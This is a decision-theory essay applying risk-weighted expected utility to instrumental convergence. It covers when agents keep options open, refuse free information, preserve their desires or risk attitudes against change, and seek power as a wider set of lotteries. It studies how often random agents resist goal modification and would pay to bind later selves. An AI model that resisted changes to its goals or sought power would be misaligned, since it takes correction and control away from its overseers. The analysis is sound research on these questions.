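The acts compared so far lead directly to a lottery. Many real acts also affect what the agent can choose later, or what it will know when it chooses. For almost any goal, an agent that maximizes expected utility usually benefits from keeping options open and learning more before deciding, but an agent with another attitude to risk may want fewer options or less information.

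### Waiting for a better prize

In Gallow's game Take or Wait, an agent is offered a new prize each day. When there are five prizes with values drawn from the same distribution, agents wait on the first day 80 percent of the time, whether they are resolute or sophisticated. The agents' risk functions make no difference, because every plan leads to one world for certain, and the REU of a certain world W is D(W). Cautious and bold agents with the same desires therefore rank the prizes in the same order, and that order doesn't change from day to day.

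The 80 percent figure depends on the common distribution. If an agent's possible feelings about the first prize vary much more widely than its feelings about the others, it will take that prize more than a fifth of the time. But the first prize is the favourite at most half the time, because the agent must at least prefer it to the second, and under pairwise neutrality the chance of that is one half.

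Chance also makes no difference if it enters only after the agent's last choice and affects all the prizes equally. Suppose each prize is a coin flip between two worlds that no other prize shares, and the coin is tossed after the agent takes the prize. Whatever the risk function, each prize is still the agent's favourite a fifth of the time, so the agent still waits 80 percent of the time.

Attitudes to risk matter if the later prizes are riskier. Suppose the agent can take a sure prize today or wait and then pick one of two coin flips. This is equivalent to choosing among the sure prize and the two flips, and the probabilities of each choice are already known. Expected utility maximizers wait about 63 percent of the time, agents with r(p) = p² about 55 percent, and agents that look only at the worst outcome 47 percent. Enough caution can therefore outweigh the appeal of having more options,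 even for an agent that keeps to its plans.

### More choices and more danger

In Gallow's Russian roulette example, the same tendency leads agents into danger, because they get to choose again only if they play and survive the one-in-six chance of death. He illustrates this with a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan. This is a simplification, because plans with more rounds of roulette leave more to chance, and all plans that begin with playing share the world in which the agent dies in the first round. The new figures below account for both facts.

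Suppose there are at most two rounds. Let s₁ and s₂ be the agent's values for taking the safe option in the first and second rounds, d₁ and d₂ its values for dying in each, and v its value for surviving both. An expected utility maximizer compares three plans:

- take the safe option at once: s₁
- play once, then take the safe option: d₁/6 + 5s₂/6
- play twice: d₁/6 + 5d₂/36 + 25v/36

The agent chooses the safe option if s₁ exceeds both other quantities. If desires are sampled from a normal distribution, the differences between s₁ and each of those quantities have a correlation ρ of about 0.633, and the probability that both differences are positive is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π, or about 0.36. The agent therefore plays 64 percent of the time.

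An agent that looks only at the worst outcome prefers playing to the safe option if d₁ is better than s₁ and either s₂ is better than s₁ or both d₂ and v are. If a newly drawn world has probability u of being better than s₁, this happens with probability u(u + (1−u)u²), which averages 23/60 when u is uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that looks only at the best outcome takes the safe option only if s₁ is the highest of the five values.

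| Probability of playing in the first round | One round | Two rounds | Very many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome only | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.64 | about 0.75 |
| Best outcome only | 0.67 | 0.80 | close to 1 |

Extra rounds make every kind of agent more willing to play. But the worst-case agents never play more than about 40 percent of the time (exactly 1 − π/(3√3)), however many later choices the game offers. Agents with milder caution still tend to play. By a rough calculation, resolute agents with r(p) = p² play the two-round game a little under 60 percent of the time.

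The worst-case agents avoid the act that could lead to several different worlds, whether or not the other act keeps them alive. If we replaced the safe option with certain death and kept the gamble the same, the table would not change, and cautious agents would mostly choose to die.

The weaker tendency that Gallow finds in sophisticated agents comes from treating all the resolute agent's plans as equally likely. If a resolute and a sophisticated expected utility maximizer have the same desires, and neither treats its choices as evidence about anything else, they make the same first choice, because the best plan at the start is also the plan that the sophisticated agent predicts it will follow. In this game, resolute and sophisticated agents at either extreme of the table also make the same first choice, but this isn't true for every risk function between them.

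### An option the agent would pay to lose

Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² is about to see a fair coin tossed. Heads gives it a world worth 1. After tails, it chooses between a sure 0.66 and a gamble that gives 1 with 80 percent probability and 0 otherwise.

Before the toss, the plan to gamble has a 90 percent chance of 1, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The plan to take the sure thing gives at least 0.66, with a ½ chance of 0.34 more, so it is worth 0.66 + ¼ × 0.34 = 0.745. But after tails, the gamble is worth only 0.8² = 0.64, and the agent prefers the sure 0.66.

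| | Sure thing | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p², before the toss | 0.745 | 0.81 |
| r(p) = p², after tails | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Expected utility, before the toss | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Expected utility, after tails | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The sure thing protects the agent from getting 0 but gives up a chance of 1. Under expected utility, avoiding 0 and keeping the chance of 1 both count half as much before the toss as after it lands tails, because the choice only matters if the coin lands tails. Under r(p) = p², the weight on getting 0 almost doubles once the coin lands tails, from 1 − r(0.9) = 0.19 to 1 − r(0.8) = 0.36, while the weight on the forgone chance of 1 rises only slightly, from r(0.9) − r(0.5) = 0.56 to r(0.8) = 0.64.

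A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the sure thing, so it values its position at 0.745. Without the sure thing, its only plan would be to gamble, which is worth 0.81. Subtracting a fixed amount from every outcome lowers REU by that amount, so the agent would give up any amount less than 0.065 to have the sure thing removed. A resolute agent keeps the sure thing available, gambles after tails as planned, and loses nothing. An expected utility maximizer prefers the gamble at both times, so it has no reason to give anything up to remove the sure thing.

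A naive agent follows whatever plan looks best at each moment, without predicting its later preferences. It plans to gamble and then takes the sure thing. Like the sophisticated agent, it ends up with a course of action worth 0.745 when judged beforehand, but it wouldn't give up anything to remove the option, because it doesn't expect its preferences to change.

A bold agent can face the same conflict. In the reversed example, a coin leads to 0 on heads and, on tails, to a choice between a sure 0.34 and a 20 percent chance of 1. After tails, an agent with the dual risk function values the gamble at 0.36, so it gambles. Before the toss, it values the plan to gamble at 0.19 and the plan to take the sure thing at 0.75 × 0.34 = 0.255, so it would give up some value to have the gamble removed.

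With random desires, such conflicts may be uncommon. Suppose heads leads to one world, and after tails the agent chooses between a second world for certain and a coin flip between two others. For an agent with r(p) = p², set the flip's worse world at 0 and its better world at 1, and let h be the value of the world after heads on that scale. After tails, the agent takes the sure world if it is worth more than ¼. Before the toss, the sure world must be worth more than

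- ¼, if h is below 0;
- ¼ − h, if h is between 0 and ⅛;
- h/3 + 1/12, if h is between ⅛ and 1;
- 5/12, if h is above 1.

The agent's preferences conflict when the value of the sure world falls between the earlier threshold and the later one. If all four values come from one uniform distribution, that happens in 5/192 of draws, or about 2.6 percent. By duality, the figure is the same for bold agents. It covers only one decision and one pair of risk functions, so 2.6 percent may not be typical. But the example with 0.66 was chosen to produce a conflict, and most random desires don't produce one.

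### Refusing free information

The coin example can also be read as a choice about information. Suppose the agent must choose between "the sure thing if tails" and "the gamble if tails", and may look at the coin first without penalty. If it doesn't look, it picks the gamble, for a prospect worth 0.81. If it looks, it will take the sure thing on tails, which lowers the prospect's value to 0.745, so a sophisticated agent refuses to look.

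The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximizer never has reason to turn down free evidence. According to *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019), gathering the evidence, updating on it and then choosing has strictly higher expected utility than choosing now if the evidence might change the agent's choice, and the same expected utility otherwise.

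The proof has two steps. Let E₁, …, E_k be the things the agent might learn. First, the expected utility of any act A is the average of its expected utilities after each piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is:

EU(A) = P(E₁)·EU(A given E₁) + … + P(E_k)·EU(A given E_k)

Second, an agent that looks can pick the best act for each piece of evidence, so every term in its sum is at least as large as the corresponding term for A. Looking is therefore at least as good as choosing any single act in advance.

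The first step fails under REU. The agent has 1 after heads and a gamble worth 0.64 after tails. These values average 0.82, but the plan to gamble is worth 0.81. Using the agent's own risk weighting instead of the plain average doesn't fix the step, because a coin flip between 0.64 and 1 is worth 0.64 + ¼ × 0.36 = 0.73 to this agent. The plan to take the sure thing is worth 0.745 whether the agent evaluates it all at once or in stages. So the agent prefers the gamble when it evaluates whole plans, but prefers the sure thing when it works backwards from the value of each stage.

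In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives an example in which neither option is safe. Three states have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in these states, and the other pays −1, 4 and 0. An agent with r(p) = p² values the first lottery at 0.28 and the second at 0.14. If it learns that the third state is false, it values the first at 1.11 and the second at 1.22, so it switches. If it learns that the third state is true, it gets 0 either way. Finding out whether the third state holds is therefore equivalent to swapping the first lottery for the second, which the agent values less, so it would rather not know.

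The economist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that the problem arises in more than one theory. Ye explains the reasoning. Suppose that, before looking at a coin, an agent prefers getting a to getting b if the coin landed tails, with the outcome on heads held fixed, but would prefer b once it knew that the coin landed tails. Looking would lead it to choose b on tails, while not looking would leave it with a, which it currently prefers. Agents with Allais preferences always face a choice of this kind. According to the "sure-thing principle", a preference between two acts should not depend on what happens in cases where both acts give the same result. Campbell-Moore and Salow report that no theory that allows any violation of this principle can require sophisticated agents always to look.

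In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes the refusal to the risk of misleading evidence. As Campbell-Moore and Salow put her idea, evidence misleads an agent if it makes it reasonable to do something that turns out worse than what the agent would otherwise have done. In the coin example, looking leaves the agent 0.34 worse off when the coin lands tails and the gamble would have paid off, which has a probability of 40 percent. It leaves the agent 0.66 better off when the gamble would have failed, which has a probability of 10 percent. The possible benefit always outweighs the risk of being misled for an agent that maximizes expected utility both before and after seeing the evidence, but it may not for an agent that puts more weight on bad outcomes.

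Even an agent that wants only accurate beliefs may have reason to avoid evidence. Buchak had suggested that gathering evidence might still be epistemically required when practical reasons count against it. Campbell-Moore and Salow treat accuracy as what the agent values and apply the risk function to it. They find that some cautious agents should avoid evidence for the sake of accuracy, though examples are harder to construct because the agent's beliefs determine both the probabilities and the values.

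### When information is safe

An REU agent can prefer to avoid information only if some uncertainty would remain after receiving it. Suppose each of two acts leads to one world on heads and another on tails. An agent that looks at the coin before choosing knows which world each act leads to, so however the coin lands, it gets at least as good a world as either act would have given it. With any increasing risk function, the agent therefore ranks looking first at least as highly as choosing without looking. Looking strictly helps when one act is better on heads and the other on tails, which happens half the time if desires are random.

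In a grand-world version, the agent may also care about having looked, so looking and not looking lead to separate sets of four worlds. With normally sampled desires, an expected utility maximizer gathers complete information by looking about 58 percent of the time. An agent that considers only the worst outcome also tends to look, with probability 41/70, or about 59 percent. It compares the lower of two maxima if it looks with the higher of two minima if it doesn't. An agent that considers only the best outcome has no such tendency and looks exactly half the time, because only its favourite of the four worlds matters whether it looks or not.

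Maximizing expected utility doesn't guarantee that an agent will welcome information in every situation. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions that Good's theorem requires, including dynamic consistency and the independence of states from acts. Gallow gives an example where that independence fails. A reliable predictor gives an agent 100 paperclips in advance if it foresees that the agent will later hand over one paperclip. Before deciding whether to hand one over, the agent learns the prediction unless it pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. The agent prefers acts that would be good news. If it knows the prediction, it will see no point in handing over a paperclip, so it can expect to end up with nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand one over and can expect to end up with 9. A sophisticated agent of this kind therefore pays the 90, even though it maximizes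 expected utility throughout.

The theorem can also fail if the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ye describes an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of four positions. The agent can bet on whether the position is odd or even, and it wins 0.4 if right and loses 0.6 if wrong. A glance at the clock rules out only the position opposite the true one, and the agent can't work out the true position from the three that remain. If the hand points to an odd position, the glance leaves one odd and two even positions, so the agent bets on even and loses. If the position is even, it bets on odd and loses. An expected utility maximizer that knows all this declines to look.

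### Keeping to the plan

The usual defence of non-expected-utility agents is that they can be resolute, meaning that they can stick to a plan once they have chosen it. Ye argues that more evidence always makes more plans available, and that an agent certain to follow the best available plan can't be made worse off by having more of them. Someone who checks the weather forecast can still take an umbrella or leave it at home whatever the forecast is, but can now also plan to take it only if rain is forecast.

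The argument extends to comparisons between two sources of information. With a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time, a person can arrange to carry an umbrella on 90 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry ones, which is impossible with a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. The person can also use the better forecast to do anything the worse one allows, by adding noise through sometimes ignoring it. Ye concludes that resolute agents should prefer the more informative of two free sources, and that this holds for REU and for most other rivals to expected utility. The conclusion requires only that adding options never makes a previously unacceptable option acceptable, which excludes some versions of regret theory.

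In the coin example, a resolute plan is worth 0.81 to an agent with r(p) = p², whether or not the agent looks at the coin. Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that resolute choice rescues the value of evidence "somewhat trivially". This case shows why, since the agent avoids harm by not letting what it sees change its mind. When information would help, the plan can specify in advance how the agent will use it. A larger set of available lotteries, which is how Tarsney understands power, can't harm a resolute agent either.

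However, a resolute agent must sometimes act against its preferences at the time. After tails, it takes a gamble worth 0.64 when it could have had 0.66. Many decision theorists think this is irrational, since the heads outcome can no longer happen and shouldn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that agents who don't maximize expected utility are either inconsistent over time or not purely guided by consequences. A resolute agent is not purely guided by consequences, since it gambles after tails partly because of what it would have received on heads.

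A sophisticated agent can get the same result by binding itself. It doesn't have to think it rational to stick to a plan it no longer likes, as long as it can make the plan hard to abandon. It might hand the decision to a machine, arrange a penalty for changing course or, more drastically, alter its later self's attitude to risk. In the coin example, any such arrangement is worthwhile if the agent loses less than 0.065 by making it.

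Sophisticated agents that can't bind themselves can still refuse information. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that this counts against REU, and Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Briggs adds a small reward for accepting the information. Suppose the agent in the coin example gets an extra 0.01 in every outcome if it looks. Looking and then taking the sure thing is worth 0.755, less than the 0.81 it gets by not looking, so a sophisticated agent still refuses. Yet if it looked and then gambled, it would get 0.01 more than it does by refusing, however the coin and the gamble turn out. Briggs holds that a rational agent shouldn't pass up a course of action that is better in every case.

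Buchak replies that this course was never available. When the agent looks, it can't choose what it will do after tails, and after tails it will prefer the sure thing. She compares the agent's earlier and later selves to two players in a game, each doing the best they can given what the other will do. The outcome may be worse for both than some alternative, but neither has made a mistake. If we instead treat the agent as a single person acting over time, the better course is available, but then it is natural to choose whole plans and be resolute. She concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and also thinks it irrational to forgo a better sequence of acts must reject REU.

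Her reply shows that the objection depends on a particular view of what an agent can choose. Predicting behaviour doesn't require deciding whether the two selves are irrational, because an agent that turns down free information plus a reward behaves the same either way. That agent will still do worse than an otherwise identical agent that can keep to a plan, by the standards both hold at the start. As with the threat of sure losses, this is a reason to make plans binding rather than to change the risk function.

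### Steadiness and expected utility

Waiting in Gallow's prize game only requires an agent to choose the certain outcome it likes best and to keep liking it best. The agent doesn't need to maximize expected utility, make resolute choices or foresee its own preferences. Seeking complete information requires equally little in small-world decisions, where an informed choice can't turn out worse than an uninformed one.

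When a chance event separates an earlier choice from a later one, an agent must meet a further condition to guarantee that options and evidence never leave it worse off. Maximizing expected utility is enough in ordinary cases, where the agent knows what it has learned and its choices are not evidence about the states they depend on. Keeping to the best initial plan is enough under any risk function, and it also works in the paperclip predictor and unmarked clock cases, where some expected utility maximizers fail. A sophisticated REU agent that can't bind itself to a plan has no such guarantee, though in the random draws calculated above it would want to lose an option less than 3 percent of the time.

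Very cautious agents may give up options even if they keep to their plans. The worst-case agents in the roulette game keep to their plans and never want an option removed, yet most of them take the safe option and give up every later choice, because they dislike the risk of trying to reach those choices. An argument that random agents will keep their options open therefore needs an assumption about how they choose over time, and another about either how risky it is to keep options open or how cautious the agents are.

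## Preserving desires and preserving attitudes to risk

An agent that can't rely on its later self to follow a plan might try to change what that later self will want. Bostrom thought that most agents would resist changes to their goals, and Gallow's results support this claim better than any other on his list. The support comes from an example that doesn't involve chance.

### Keeping desires when outcomes are certain

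In the example, the agent can keep its desires and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two worlds. If it changes them, it gets a different world. It therefore keeps them with probability 2/3 if the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution. The outcomes are certain, so the result holds for every risk function.

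Gallow's general conditions allow some values to vary more widely than others, so the probability that the agent keeps its desires can be anywhere between one half and three quarters. Changing desires leads to one world, which has an even chance of being better than each of the other two. It is therefore better than both at most half the time and, by Proposition 5, at least a quarter of the time. If the values all come from one distribution, the agent is more likely to keep its desires when doing so lets it choose from more outcomes. With ten outcomes instead of two, it keeps its desires ten times in eleven.

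The tendency depends on the later self acting on its new desires. If the agent could change its desires and still carry out an earlier plan, as a thoroughly resolute agent would, it could also get b with changed desires. Two worlds would then be available whether it kept or changed its desires, so it would keep them only half the time.

Some goals also give an agent a reason to change them. Gallow imagines an agent that has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes the agent want instead to press the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button reverses the change. The agent's best move is to press the left button, even though doing so changes its goal.

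### When the agent can't predict its new desires

Attitudes to risk start to matter if the agent doesn't know what its new desires would make it choose. Suppose the new desires are drawn at random, so that the later self is equally likely to choose a or b. An agent that changes its desires then has an equal chance of ending up in either of two worlds, while one that keeps its desires still gets the better of two other worlds.

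An agent that looks only at the worst outcome changes its desires only if both worlds in the flip are better than both of the others, which happens one time in six. An agent that looks only at the best outcome changes them if its favourite of the four worlds is in the flip, which happens half the time.

For other agents, let w = r(½) be the weight on the better world of the flip, and let s = w² + (1−w)². With normally sampled desires, the agent changes them with probability

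2 × [1/8 + (2 arcsin ρ₁ + arcsin ρ₂)/4π], where ρ₁ = (2w − 1)/√(2 + 2s) and ρ₂ = s/(1 + s)

The expression in brackets is the probability that three correlated normal variables are all positive. The first is the utility of one of the flip's worlds minus the utility of the other. The other two are the flip's REU minus the utility of each of the two worlds the agent could reach with its present desires. The factor of 2 is there because either of the flip's worlds may be the better one.

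| Agents | Probability of keeping their desires |
|---|---|
| Worst outcome only | 0.833 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.777 |
| Expected utility | 0.696 |
| Dual of p² | 0.598 |
| Best outcome only | 0.500 |

The more cautious agents are, the more strongly they tend to preserve their desires, and only the most extreme boldness removes this tendency. In a population split evenly between agents with the risk function p² and agents with its dual, agents keep their desires about 69 percent of the time, almost the same as expected utility maximizers.

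### Keeping a risk function

An agent's risk function could also change while its desires stay the same. If each option in the later choice leads to a known world, the change doesn't affect what the later self picks. An agent that cares about the change for its own sake compares the better of the two worlds where it keeps its risk function with the better of the two where the function changes. If the values of all four worlds are drawn from the same distribution, it keeps its risk function exactly half the time.

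If the later choice includes a gamble, a later self with a different risk function may not choose what the agent now prefers. An unchanged later self will, as long as no chance event comes before that choice. In that case, if all values are drawn from the same distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to keep its risk function than to change it, whether it is cautious, bold or neutral.

In the coin example from the previous section, a coin is tossed before the agent chooses, and tails leads to a choice between a sure 0.66 and an 80 percent chance of 1. Before the toss, an agent with r(p) = p² values its position at 0.745, because it foresees that it will take the sure 0.66. A later self that maximized expected utility would gamble, and the agent now values that prospect at 0.81. By its present standards, the agent therefore does better if it becomes an expected utility maximizer before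 the coin lands.

A much smaller change would be enough, since the later self gambles if its risk function is pᵏ with k below about 1.86. A larger change can do harm. Suppose the sure thing were worth 0.77. The agent would then want its later self to take it, because before the toss that plan is worth 0.8275 and the plan to gamble is worth 0.81. A later self with r(p) = p² would take the sure thing, but an expected utility maximizer would gamble.

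We can work out which risk function the agent would like its later self to have. If heads brings the best outcome, then a chance q of reaching some level after tails is a chance of ½ + q/2 before the toss. The agent wants its later self to give this chance the weight

[r(½ + q/2) − r(½)] / [1 − r(½)]

For r(p) = p², this comes to (q² + 2q)/3, which is cautious, but less so than q². At q = 0.8 it is about 0.747, so the later self would take the sure thing only if it were worth more than that. If heads brings the *worst* outcome, the desired weight is r(q/2)/r(½), which equals q² for the same r, so the agent wants no change. The attitude the agent wants its later self to have therefore depends on what it would have received had the coin landed the other way.

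For an expected utility maximizer, both formulas give q. Such an agent never gains by changing its later attitude to risk if its desires are stable and its choices are not evidence about anything else.

The earlier decision can show how often random desires would give an agent a reason to change. Heads leads to one world, and tails leads to a choice between a second world and a coin flip between two others, with all four values drawn from one uniform distribution. If the flip's worse world is worth 0 and its better world 1, a later self with r(p) = p² and one that maximizes expected utility disagree when the sure world is worth between ¼ and ½. That interval is a quarter of the gap between the flip's two worlds. The gap is on average a third of the whole range, so the two selves disagree in ⅓ × ¼ = 1/12 of draws.

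Within that interval, the agent with r(p) = p² is glad of the change only if the sure world falls below the threshold it applied before the toss. This happens with heads worth more than 1 in 1/72 of all draws, and with heads worth between ½ and 1 in another 1/144, for a total of 1/48.

| Agent now | Later self | Change helps | Change harms | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | Expected utility | 1/48 | 3/48 | 44/48 |
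| Expected utility | r(p) = p² | 0 | 4/48 | 44/48 |

An offer to become an expected utility maximizer is therefore three times as likely to harm this cautious agent as to help it. If the agent can instead pick whichever risk function suits the decision, it gains in the 2.6 percent of draws where its earlier and later preferences conflict, and it never loses. Sophisticated REU agents that can choose the replacement have no general tendency to preserve their attitude to risk, though they would usually turn down a replacement that someone else had picked. A resolute agent does not need a new risk function, because it follows its plan with the one it already has.

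### Changing desires to carry out a plan

In the coin example, the agent could also get its later self to gamble by changing that self's desires but not its risk function. If the later self valued the sure thing at 0.63 instead of 0.66, it would prefer the gamble, which it values at 0.64. The agent still values the sure thing at 0.66, and by its present desires the change raises the value of its position from 0.745 to 0.81.

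This is an exception to the usual argument for desire preservation. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that a system that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never choose an act that it foresees would alter that function, because it would then stop maximizing the original function. The argument concerns systems that maximize expected utility. For an agent with r(p) = p², a later self that keeps maximizing the original function can be worse, by the agent's present valuation, than one that doesn't.

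The exception is small when desires are random. Suppose that, in the decision with four uniform values, someone offers the agent new desires that are certain to make it gamble after tails. An expected utility maximizer that doesn't care about the change itself never gains from accepting, and it loses in half of draws. An agent with r(p) = p² gains in 1/48 of draws and loses in 27/48, so it still has a strong tendency to keep its desires.

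Researchers who build risk-sensitive learning systems have run into the same inconsistency. Some of these systems use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only an act's worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. (For the worst tenth, this is REU with a risk function that stays at 0 up to p = 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1.) *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) notes that mishandling sensitivity to risk can make choices inconsistent over time, that this inconsistency can call for burdensome commitments, and that researchers have developed variants of CVaR to deal with it. A system that is already consistent over time has less reason to alter its later self.

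### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the agent has judged every change by its present attitude to risk. Richard Pettigrew, in *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes*, asks how someone should choose when an experience might change their attitude to risk and neither the old attitude nor the new one seems privileged.

In his example, a doctor has to treat an unconscious patient who has one of two ailments.

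| | Ailment 1 (25%) | Ailment 2 (75%) | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 | 7.75 | 7.19 |
| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6.5 |

The patient currently has r(p) = p² and would choose Treatment 1. But if they get Treatment 1 and turn out to have Ailment 2, they will become risk-neutral and wish they had received Treatment 2. In the other three cases, their attitude to risk stays the same.

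For changing desires, Pettigrew had already proposed valuing each world at an average of the values the person's earlier and later selves assign to it. That doesn't work for risk functions. A risk function combines the values of several worlds into one evaluation of an act, and under Treatment 1 the patient's later risk function differs from one world to the other. Averaging would therefore produce two risk functions, with no principled way to decide which should evaluate the treatment.

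He then tries Pietro Cibinel's idea that we should limit the complaints people could legitimately make. A person has a complaint if they would have chosen differently and ended up better off. Treatment 1 could produce a complaint of strength 3 (10 − 7, with Ailment 2), and Treatment 2 a complaint of strength 8 (10 − 2, with Ailment 1). Minimizing the worst complaint favours Treatment 1, but that rule is extremely cautious and ignores how likely each complaint is. If we weigh the complaints by their probabilities, the expected complaint is 2.25 for Treatment 1 and 2 for Treatment 2, which favours Treatment 2. Weighing them with r(p) = p² favours Treatment 1 again. So we need to know which attitude to risk to use before we can compare the complaints.

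Pettigrew's last attempt is to build risk attitudes into the utilities, rescaling them so that an act's ordinary expected utility equals its REU. Suppose one act gives a utility of 9 or 1 with equal probability, and another gives 4 or 5. With r(p) = p², 9 becomes 4.5 and 1 becomes 1.5, while 4 becomes 6 and 5 becomes 2.5. Someone who took the second act and got the better outcome would then have to wish for the worse one. Pettigrew finds these utilities too strange to accept and leaves the problem open.

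A less strange method, used earlier for coin flips, is to subtract the difference between an act's expected utility and its REU from each of its outcomes. The two acts then give 7 or −1 and 3.75 or 4.75, so the better outcomes stay better. But this doesn't solve Pettigrew's problem either. Suppose the doctor goes entirely by the utilities the patient will have after the treatment. Treatment 1 is then worth about 7.61 with the subtraction method and about 5.88 with Pettigrew's rescaling, while Treatment 2 is worth 6.5 with both. The two methods agree when the risk function is fixed, but here, where it can change, subtraction recommends Treatment 1 and rescaling recommends Treatment 2.

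*Value of risk in transformative experience* objects to Pettigrew's earlier solution for changing desires as well. It argues that risk is part of what makes some transformative experiences valuable, and that the standard way of assigning utilities can't capture that part because it measures how much a person values sure outcomes.

If an agent consults only its present attitudes, as the agents in the random-desires model do, we can predict what it will do without answering Pettigrew's question. Faced with the patient's choice, it takes Treatment 1. It has no further choice to make, so the change in its risk function affects only how it looks back on the decision. An agent that gave weight to its later attitudes or desires would have less reason to preserve the ones it has now.

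### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent makes no instrumental mistake by abandoning a goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence concerns means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. An agent is means-irrational if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before an agent abandons a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve that goal, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. What they call the timing problem is that there is therefore no time at which the agent fails to take the means to a goal it has.

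In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely and is usually rational. The paper's claim is only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving up a goal, not that AI systems will do so.

The most developed reply in the discussion adapts one of the paper's own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides not to, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is declining to do something necessary for that.

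The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that an agent normally shouldn't act in a way that will leave it without the means it needs later, but makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent can then fail only after it has lost the goal. The critic replies that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, and that Marian can fail to take them while she still has the goal, even if the time when the wall should have been painted comes later.

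I think the critic is right about an agent like Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whatever she comes to want later. It may also be a mistake to look for a single irrational moment. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone may be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. If that is possible, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if no single decision of hers breaks a rule.

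Much of the disagreement is about what it takes to have a goal. Other commenters pointed out that an agent that judges the whole future by its present goals has a reason to protect them, while one that judges each moment by the goals it has at that moment would like to acquire very easy goals. Southan instead has in mind an agent that doesn't regard it as a failure if a goal goes unmet after the agent has dropped it. Random desires can include such agents, because a desire function may give any value to a world in which the agent drops its goal. Gallow's result describes how often such a world ranks highest, which doesn't depend on whether keeping the goal is a requirement of rationality or just the agent's preference.

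Neither the timing argument nor the reply to it depends on expected utility, because both concern means that are certain to be needed. If Marian can secure a result she now prefers by pressing the button, and sacrifices nothing by doing so, pressing it is the better choice under every increasing risk function. Attitudes to risk affect how much she would give up to protect the goal when it might survive anyway. Suppose a blue wall is worth 1 to her and an unpainted one 0, and that her goal has a 90 percent chance of lasting the night without the button. If pressing it guarantees a blue wall, she would give up to 0.10 to press it as an expected utility maximizer, up to 0.19 with r(p) = p², and only up to 0.01 with the dual function.

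## Seeking power as a wider range of possible lotteries

Survival, money, information and better technology would each help an agent bring about more of the things it might want. Tarsney suggests that many of the items on lists like Bostrom's are forms of power, which he understands as the ability to influence the probabilities of different outcomes. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so we can ask how often agents with random desires choose the more powerful of two positions.

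### Tarsney's framework

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree, which branches at the agent's choices and at chance events with known probabilities. Each path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes, so each tree has a set of available lotteries. For example, suppose an agent can choose either outcome a for certain or a coin flip between b and c. By tossing its own coin to decide, it can also get a with probability ½ and b and c with probability ¼ each.

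Tarsney works with small worlds, so different branches can lead to the same outcome. In a grand-world decision, no two acts make the same lottery available, so his simplest comparisons of power would not apply.

Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. Tarsney calls the utilities randomly generated if they meet three conditions:

- they have permutation symmetry;
- no region of possible utilities has probability zero;
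- the agent almost never gives every outcome the same utility.

Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values are independent or symmetric around a mean.

He then ranks positions by power and asks whether random agents tend to choose the higher-ranked of two. A ranking is weakly convergent if random agents are at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if they are more likely to, and absolutely convergent if they choose it with probability 1. Each definition must be met for every distribution of utilities that satisfies the three conditions. Agents break ties at random.

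| Ranking | When position 1 gives more power than position 2 | Tarsney's result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Set 1 contains all of set 2 and something more | Strict (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | Set 2 lies in the interior of set 1 | Absolute (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | Set 1 contains a relabelled copy of set 2 and something more | Weak (Proposition 3) |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of set 2 lies in the interior of set 1 | Strict (Proposition 4) |

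Tarsney proves these results for expected utility maximizers. The extensions to REU below are new and begin with resolute agents, which value a position by the REU of the best lottery they could get from it.

### When one position offers everything another does

Since a larger set of lotteries can't harm a resolute agent, whatever its risk function, inclusion is weakly convergent without any appeal to linearity.

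Tarsney uses inclusion to support two familiar instrumental goals, staying alive and gaining information. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and with some idealization, a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so staying alive never shrinks the set of available lotteries. Free information never shrinks it either. Gallow found even odds between protecting one's life and ending it because his agents may care about the difference between dying and surviving without acting, a difference that Tarsney's idealization removes.

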